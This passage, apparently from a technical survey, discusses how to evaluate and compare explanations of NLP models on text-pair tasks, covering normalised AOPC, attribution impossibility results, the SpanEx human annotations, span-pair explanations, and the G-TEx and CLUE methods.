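The mixed difference is $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2$. It would be 0 if the model added up a separate effect for each instrument. The value isn't comparable with the 0.6 from removal, because the reference is now the other instrument rather than a blank. It also doesn't show how the model compares the two words. A model that treats any two different words as a conflict would give the same result, so testing for this would take a further edit, such as replacing "banjo" with "instrument".

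### Comparing explanations of different models

Raw AOPC scores are unsuitable for comparing models, because the best possible score differs from one model to the next. Edin and colleagues show this with two functions of four words that all equal 1:

$$f_3 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4) \qquad f_4 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$$

No ordering of the words gives a comprehensiveness above 0.6 for $f_3$, while the best ordering for $f_4$ gives 0.925. Comprehensiveness also depends on how many words a model relies on. Perfectly correct scores gave 0.75 for a linear function that uses all four words and 0.90 for one that depends mostly on a single word. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports the same bias in deletion tests of models that produce their own explanations.

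The limits vary in real models as well. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Normalised AOPC places each score between its limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

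Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and the 15 words of the running example can be removed in about 1.3 trillion orders. Edin and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends a small number of promising orders one word at a time. Keeping five orders at each step was enough for most datasets, and a 100-word input took about a minute on a modern graphics processor. News articles required keeping 1,000 orders, perhaps because some words matter only when removed together.

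Normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods for a single model. The ranking was somewhat less stable on SNLI, the only dataset of text pairs in the study, where the correlation between comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation was 0.81, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 on the other long-text datasets. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising when comparing models or judging a score by itself.

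Normalising the score does not solve the pairing problem. In Model 1, with the output scaled to 1, removing $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ in that order gives drops of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Removing $a_1$ and $b_2$ first gives drops of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.875. These averages are the lower and upper limits, so an explanation that lists the true pairs gets a normalised score of 0, and one that lists the false pairs gets 1.

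### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change when the model hasn't learned from the real labels. One check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and recalculates the scores. Another trains the model on shuffled labels. If the explanation barely changes, it mostly reflects the input rather than what the model learned. Janizek and colleagues report that integrated Hessians passed both checks.

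Methods that link similar words are especially worth checking this way. In the running example, multiplying the input vectors of the two texts always links "man" with "man", whatever the rest of the network does.

However, some similarity between the two explanations is legitimate. In a Siamese encoder, both copies of "man" start from the same vector and pass through the same network, so they may stay similar even with random weights, and a faithful explanation would then link them. Links between different words, such as "guitar" and "banjo", are more informative because they depend more on training. Passing the check shows only that the scores depend on the weights, so the explanation could still link the wrong words.

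### Models with a known answer

When an explanation does badly on a real model, the explanation, the model or the test may be at fault. Testing on a model whose correct explanation is known in advance removes much of this uncertainty. The digit-matching and noun-matching tests of BiLRP do this. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), the Archipelago paper, applied several detection methods to functions with known interactions and measured how reliably each method ranked interacting pairs above other pairs.

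As a check for when the answer isn't known, the same paper measured how much the list of top pairs overlapped before and after averaging over one more context. If the list keeps changing, the user hasn't sampled enough contexts, though a stable list can still be wrong.

Researchers can also use cases with known answers to check the tests themselves. For features inside a language model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains that a correlation near zero between the attributions and the measured effects could mean either that the attributions are unfaithful or that the test can't detect faithfulness.

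To separate these possibilities, the study takes sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deletes that word. Removing a positive word should lower the model's preference for the positive label. The sentences contain only one such word because a second would still carry the sentiment after the deletion. For a second set, the study adds a short clause with a positive or negative word to sentences that have none. If the test misses even these changes, a low score on ordinary text means little.

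The four-word models are a convenient starting point because they take a few lines of code and their true pairs are known. A good pair method distinguishes Model 1 from Model 2, and a good test ranks the true pairs above others. Success on these small models doesn't guarantee success on BERT, where the word vectors are correlated and many words interact at once.

### What no attribution method can guarantee

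Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on single-feature methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For sufficiently flexible models, a user who relies on these scores alone can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature near its actual value.

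A model with one input shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the actual input minus the output at the reference. If this difference is 0.6, the score is 0.6 whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the actual input. The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the input and compensate further away, so their scores are equal.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues also tested what happens in practice, using tabular data and images but no text. On both, Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output about as well as random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data, but no method did better on the images.

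The theorem's implications for words depend on whether the question is about removing a word or replacing it. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. A word's presence has only two values, so the theorem doesn't show that removal scores are uninformative about removal. But a score measured against padding may not indicate how the prediction would change if "banjo" became "ukulele".

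*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, one model can rely more on the first while an equally good model relies more on the second. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete, meaning that it always places one of the two features above the other. A proof-checking program has verified the central proof, which takes four lines.

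This limits what an explanation can show about a task, but not what it can show about one fixed model. If "electric" and "guitar" usually occur together in the training data, a retrained model might match "banjo" with "electric" more strongly. A faithful explanation would have to change with the model, so its scores need recalculating after every retraining.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely, then answering it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. The mixed difference does this for a single suspected match.

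## Comparing explanations with human judgement and putting them to use

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still be useless to its reader, so Sun treats usefulness as a third property, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. To measure plausibility for two texts, researchers need to know which phrases people match when they explain a label. SpanEx, a dataset that Ray Choudhury and colleagues published in 2023, records these matches, whereas the e-SNLI highlights mark only single words.

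### Which phrases people match

SpanEx contains 7,071 pairs of texts, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. Three professional annotators worked on every pair. They linked phrases in one text to phrases in the other and gave each link one of three relations:

- synonym, if both phrases mean the same, such as "two young children" and "two kids";
- antonym, if they exclude each other, such as "one tan girl" and "a boy";
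- hypernym, if one is more general than the other, such as "dinner" compared with "French dinner".

Annotators first linked the longest related phrases, then the shortest ones inside them. In the pair about two women running and two men walking, "two women" and "two men" are a long antonym pair, and "women" and "men" are a short one. The guidelines use "antonym" broadly, giving "parent" and "child" as an example, so "guitar" and "banjo" would presumably qualify. A program added links between identical words and marked the phrases that had no counterpart.

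Each label requires certain relations. For FEVER, the evidence takes the place of the premise and the claim that of the hypothesis.

| Label | What the annotators had to find |
|---|---|
| Entailment | For every part of the hypothesis, a synonym or a more specific phrase in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one antonym pair |
| Neutral | A hypothesis phrase that is more specific than its counterpart, or has none |

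By these rules, "All workers joined for a French dinner" entails "All workers joined for a dinner", but the reverse pair is neutral. The rules are a simplification. Negation, for example, reverses the direction of entailment, so "nobody had dinner" entails "nobody had a French dinner" even though the hypothesis is more specific.

SpanEx annotators saw the correct label before they began, so the dataset records how people justify a label they already know. Someone who has to work out the label might rely on other phrases. The guidelines also allowed antonyms only in contradictions, and pairs that broke a rule went back for correction. The link between antonyms and contradictions in SpanEx therefore results from the guidelines and is not a finding about people.

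The annotators often chose different phrases. The table shows how many of the manually linked pairs all three annotators found. The looser count requires only one shared word in each of the two phrases.

| Phrases | Exactly the same | At least one shared word on each side |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, short | 11% | 20% |
| SNLI, long | 24% | 65% |
| FEVER, short | 15% | 33% |
| FEVER, long | 33% | 68% |

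Much of the disagreement over long phrases was about where a phrase begins and ends. For short phrases, the annotators seem to have picked different reasons, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard as complementary. When all three annotators marked the same pair, they usually gave it the same relation. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement, was between 69 and 92. Seeing the label probably made this easier, since an entailment label rules out antonyms.

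### Whether models rely on the same phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues then tested six BERT-family models. For each relation, they removed its phrases or kept only those phrases, then ranked the relations by how much this changed the prediction. If the models work as the rules suggest, antonyms should matter most for contradictions, and synonyms or more specific premise phrases should matter most for entailments.

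There were 36 rankings, one for each combination of dataset, label, phrase length and measure. A relevant relation ranked first in 23 of them (64%). A random ranking would achieve about 30%, because two relations count as relevant for entailment and two for neutral, so agreement with the rules was well above chance. Agreement was higher on SNLI (14 of 18) than on FEVER (9 of 18). The long antonym phrases in FEVER average 6.5 words, and many of those words probably don't affect the model.

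Removing a pair that all three annotators had marked affected the models more than removing a pair that only one had marked. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models share people's biases. Alternatively, some conflicts, such as "man" and "woman", may be so obvious that both people and models detect them. In either case, a removal test can't show that the models matched the two phrases with each other.

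The two BERT models that distinguish upper and lower case relied least on the relevant relations in the FEVER claims that were refuted or lacked evidence. This result is hard to interpret because the models also scored only 68.9% and 46.8% on the annotated claims, compared with 86.2% and 87.2% on the full test set. Such a large drop more likely comes from a difference in how the texts were prepared than from ignoring the relations, because the annotated claims are a random selection from the test set.

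### Single words, word pairs and span pairs

Sun and colleagues (2025) used SpanEx to judge single-word, word-pair and span-pair explanations. They built each type with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, using layer-wise attention attribution as the word-pair version of integrated gradients. They used the same 12 cases as in their removal tests, with BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER, and allowed every type the same number of words.

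| Property | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does the label change without these words? | Single words led in 7 cases, word pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | Does the label survive with only these words? | Span pairs led in 7 cases, single words in 3 |
| Simulatability | Do the explanations help predict the model's output? | Span pairs led in 9 cases |
| Complexity | Are the scores concentrated on a few items? | Single words and span pairs did about equally well, word pairs worse |
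| Agreement with people | Do the explanations match human annotations? | Word pairs and span pairs did better than single words |

Simulatability is meant to measure how well someone who sees the explanations can predict what the model will do. Sun and colleagues replaced the person with a second model of the same architecture, trained to reproduce the first model's labels. One copy of this second model saw only the texts. The other saw them with angle brackets around the words or phrases of the explanation and a number for their rank. The score is

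$$\mathrm{Sim} = F_1(\text{with explanations}) - F_1(\text{without explanations})$$

Span pairs produced the largest gain, 7.9 points. Unlike the removal tests, this test preserves the information about which spans are paired, because both members of a pair are marked with the same number. It doesn't show whether the second model used those numbers.

The second model also received explanations at test time. These depend on the first model's prediction, so they could reveal the label through patterns that a person would never notice. Sun and colleagues consider leakage a problem for written explanations and avoided it by adding no new content to the text, but this doesn't rule out leakage through subtler patterns. They cite earlier work in which automated and human simulatability were correlated, but they didn't run their own tests with people.

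Complexity, the entropy of the top scores, is a poor measure of how much there is to read. Three span pairs with twelve words have the same entropy as three single words if their scores are distributed the same way.

### Matching the right partners

Sun and colleagues measured agreement with people by average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

$P_i$ is the share of the top $i$ items that people marked, and $R_i$ is the share of all human-marked items that appear in the top $i$. The measure is high when the human choices are near the top of the list. The table gives the results when the items are whole pairs, so a word with the wrong partner doesn't count.

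| Model, dataset and type | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, span pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| BERT, SNLI, word pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| BERT, FEVER, span pairs | 19.9 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 19.3 |
| BERT, FEVER, word pairs | 4.0 | 10.3 | 21.3 | 10.2 |
| BART, SNLI, span pairs | 37.4 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| BART, SNLI, word pairs | 32.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 13.8 |
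| BART, FEVER, span pairs | 22.9 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| BART, FEVER, word pairs | 4.7 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Span pairs beat their random baseline in 11 of 12 cases and word pairs in 9. Most margins on FEVER are small, and three word-pair results there are worse than random.

The scores rise sharply when the pairs are split into individual words, to between 63 and 86 for word pairs and span pairs. But random choices then score 66 to 77, because people had marked most of the words. Span pairs beat this random baseline in 7 of 12 cases, and single words do so in only 2. It is thus fairly easy to find words that people consider relevant, but much harder to pair them as people do.

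### Comprehensive or plausible

Span pairs agreed best with the human pairs but never scored highest on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in a phrase, which help a reader but use up part of the word budget. They find the same trade-off in the Shapley-based explanations, which were comprehensive but agreed poorly with the human pairs. The table supports this for BERT, but for BART, span pairs based on Shapley values agreed better with the human pairs than span pairs based on integrated gradients did.

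The measures may account for some of the tension. The human reference consists largely of phrase pairs, which favours explanations of the same form. Comprehensiveness can also penalise correct matches, as it did in the four-word example, so an explanation with correct matches could agree with people and still score badly. Sun and colleagues broke the pairs up into words, so their figures can't be used to tell these possibilities apart. Their models are also small, so it is unclear whether the same ranking of explanation types would hold for a large chat model.

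A similar tension appears in somewhat larger models that select their own evidence. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave translated e-SNLI and FEVER examples to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to predict a label, copy the decisive words from the input and write a short explanation, either in the input language or in English. The copied words were always in the input language, so the researchers could remove them in the same way whichever language the explanation used.

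On e-SNLI, asking Qwen for an English explanation changed which words it copied. For Bengali, the overlap between these words and the human explanations rose from 0.38 to 0.51. For Hindi, comprehensiveness fell from 0.72 to 0.46 and sufficiency rose from 0.25 to 0.39. Accuracy changed by at most 0.01 in any language.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence had come to summarise the case for the label well, but that the model could often reach the label without it. Longer quotations alone wouldn't explain this, because they would normally raise both measures. Overlap with the evidence people chose didn't always improve either. For Chinese, Qwen's overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.52, and comprehensiveness also fell. Because the evidence was a plain list of words, the study doesn't show which words in one text were matched with which words in the other. The practical advice for auditing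 a sentence-pair model on non-English texts is to request explanations in the input language.

### Written explanations guided by highlights

Many users would rather read a sentence than a matrix. Language models can write such a sentence easily, but it may have little to do with how they reached the label. G-TEx, the method presented in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, tries to tie the text to the model's highlights:

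1. Train a model, T5-large or BART-large, to predict the label only.
2. Extract single words, word pairs or span pairs from its attention weights.
3. Turn them into a graph whose nodes are the input tokens. Edges connect the highlighted words with each other, or the two sides of each pair.
4. Insert a layer that uses this graph three quarters of the way up the encoder, and train the model to produce both a label and a written explanation.

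The new layer mixes each token's vector with those of the tokens linked to it:

$$h'_v = \sigma\Big(W\big[h_v \oplus \mathrm{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\,h_u\big]\Big)$$

where $h_v$ is the vector of token $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of tokens linked to it, $\oplus$ joins two vectors, $W$ contains learned weights and $\sigma$ is an activation function. If "guitar" and "banjo" form a pair, each receives information from the other just before the model writes its explanation.

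The faithfulness test makes 16 variants of each input by inserting a random adjective before a noun. If the insertion changes the label, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. An example counts as unfaithful if the explanation leaves out the word for at least one variant that changes the label. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful examples on e-SNLI.

| Method | T5 | BART |
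|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| Span pairs listed after the input | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| Graph of single words | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Graph of word pairs | 11.0 | 15.7 |
| Graph of span pairs | 10.1 | 14.6 |

Results varied by one or two points between training runs, so the three graphs did about equally well. Listing the span pairs after the input, without a graph, gave more than half of the improvement. Some of the gain comes from the model's label changing less often. The published rates imply that an insertion changed T5's label in about 37% of examples without highlights and 30% with the graph of span pairs. Among the examples whose label changed, the unfaithful share fell from 47.7% to 33.3%, so the explanations improved as well.

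The largest reported gain, 12.2 points, came from highlighting single words on a different task, choosing which of two statements defies common sense. The first part of the input in that task is always the same question, so there is little to match between the parts. With T5, highlighting span pairs made the explanations less faithful than highlighting nothing. These results support choosing the type of explanation to suit the task.

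The highlights come from the first model, but the second model makes the final prediction and writes the explanation, and the two can reach their labels in different ways. The test doesn't address this weakness in the design. Requiring the explanation to mention a word is also a weak check, because an explanation can name "banjo" without saying that it conflicts with "guitar".

Three doctoral students rated 100 explanations per system on a scale of 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, the explanations guided by word pairs were rated highest for overall quality, at 6.37. They also scored highest for avoiding redundancy, but only slightly above the model without highlights (5.95 versus 5.86).

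### Explaining why a fact-checker is unsure

CLUE, which Sun and colleagues published in its final form in 2026, explains a model's doubt instead of its verdict. When one source supports a claim and another refutes it, a confidence of 60% doesn't tell the user where the conflict is. CLUE measures the uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the three labels:

$$u = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

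This is 0 if the model is certain and 1.10 if all three labels are equally likely. The system then prompts the model to explain its uncertainty, giving it the three highest-ranked span pairs and their relation labels.

A second version also steers the model's attention in the 100 attention heads whose removal changed the uncertainty most on a separate set of examples. In these heads, it multiplies the weights of all words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and rescales the rest.

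Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect the uncertainty by inserting random adjectives and adverbs and measuring how much the entropy changed. A faithful explanation should mention insertions with large effects more often than those with small ones. The table gives the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the explanation mentions the insertion, for a set of health claims (HealthVer) and a more varied set (DRUID). The baseline prompts the model to find the important span pairs itself.

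| Model and dataset | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improved every result, and steering improved them further. But even the best correlation is weak, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Four of the six results with steering were statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the certainty because it treats all 7,200 insertions as independent, even though each example supplied 12 of them. The choice of model also matters. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.12 on HealthVer with the baseline prompt alone,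 and 0.18 with steering.

The written explanations also follow the span pairs only loosely. With steering, Qwen's explanations on HealthVer mentioned 44% of the pairs it was given, and 53% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those given. A user who wants to know which matches the system found should therefore see the list of pairs next to the explanation.

Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from the baseline and one from each of the two versions of CLUE, so a random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. In the study, a CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time for overall quality, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for avoiding redundancy. The average ranks for overall quality were 1.97 for the baseline and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE, where 1 is best.

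The participants also hardly agreed with each other. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was below 0.16 in 18 of 20 measurements. The study offers some support for CLUE on helpfulness and redundancy, but almost none on overall quality. Sun and colleagues see a mild conflict between faithfulness and plausibility, because people preferred the less faithful version overall. But the average ranks, 1.91 and 1.93, are too close to support this, and the version with steering had the better average rank for helpfulness.

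### What people rely on

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) examines how non-experts use such explanations when they judge a claim. Participants assessed both the claim and the AI system's prediction, and they could open the underlying evidence. The study varied the type of explanation, how certain the system was and whether its prediction was correct.

Participants relied on the evidence in every condition. They consulted the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed incomplete or wrong. They also tried to judge how reliable the sources were, although the study had deliberately removed the sources' names. According to Sun and colleagues, participants in this study found an explanation of the uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a number alone.

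Readers open the evidence mainly when a written explanation looks flawed, so a fluent but unfaithful one could make them less likely to check the evidence and find an error. This makes faithfulness more important for written explanations. Warren calls for more research on how to present evidence.

Span pairs could help here, because each one points to a particular place in the evidence. An interface could highlight both phrases within the full passages and name the source, so that readers can check the match in context. The CLUE participants saw the finished explanations but not the span pairs, so their rankings don't show whether such highlights help. A better test would give people a task, as Barlaug did when he asked them to edit records until a matcher's decision changed. For fact-checking, people could try to spot the system's wrong verdicts with and without the highlighted pairs.
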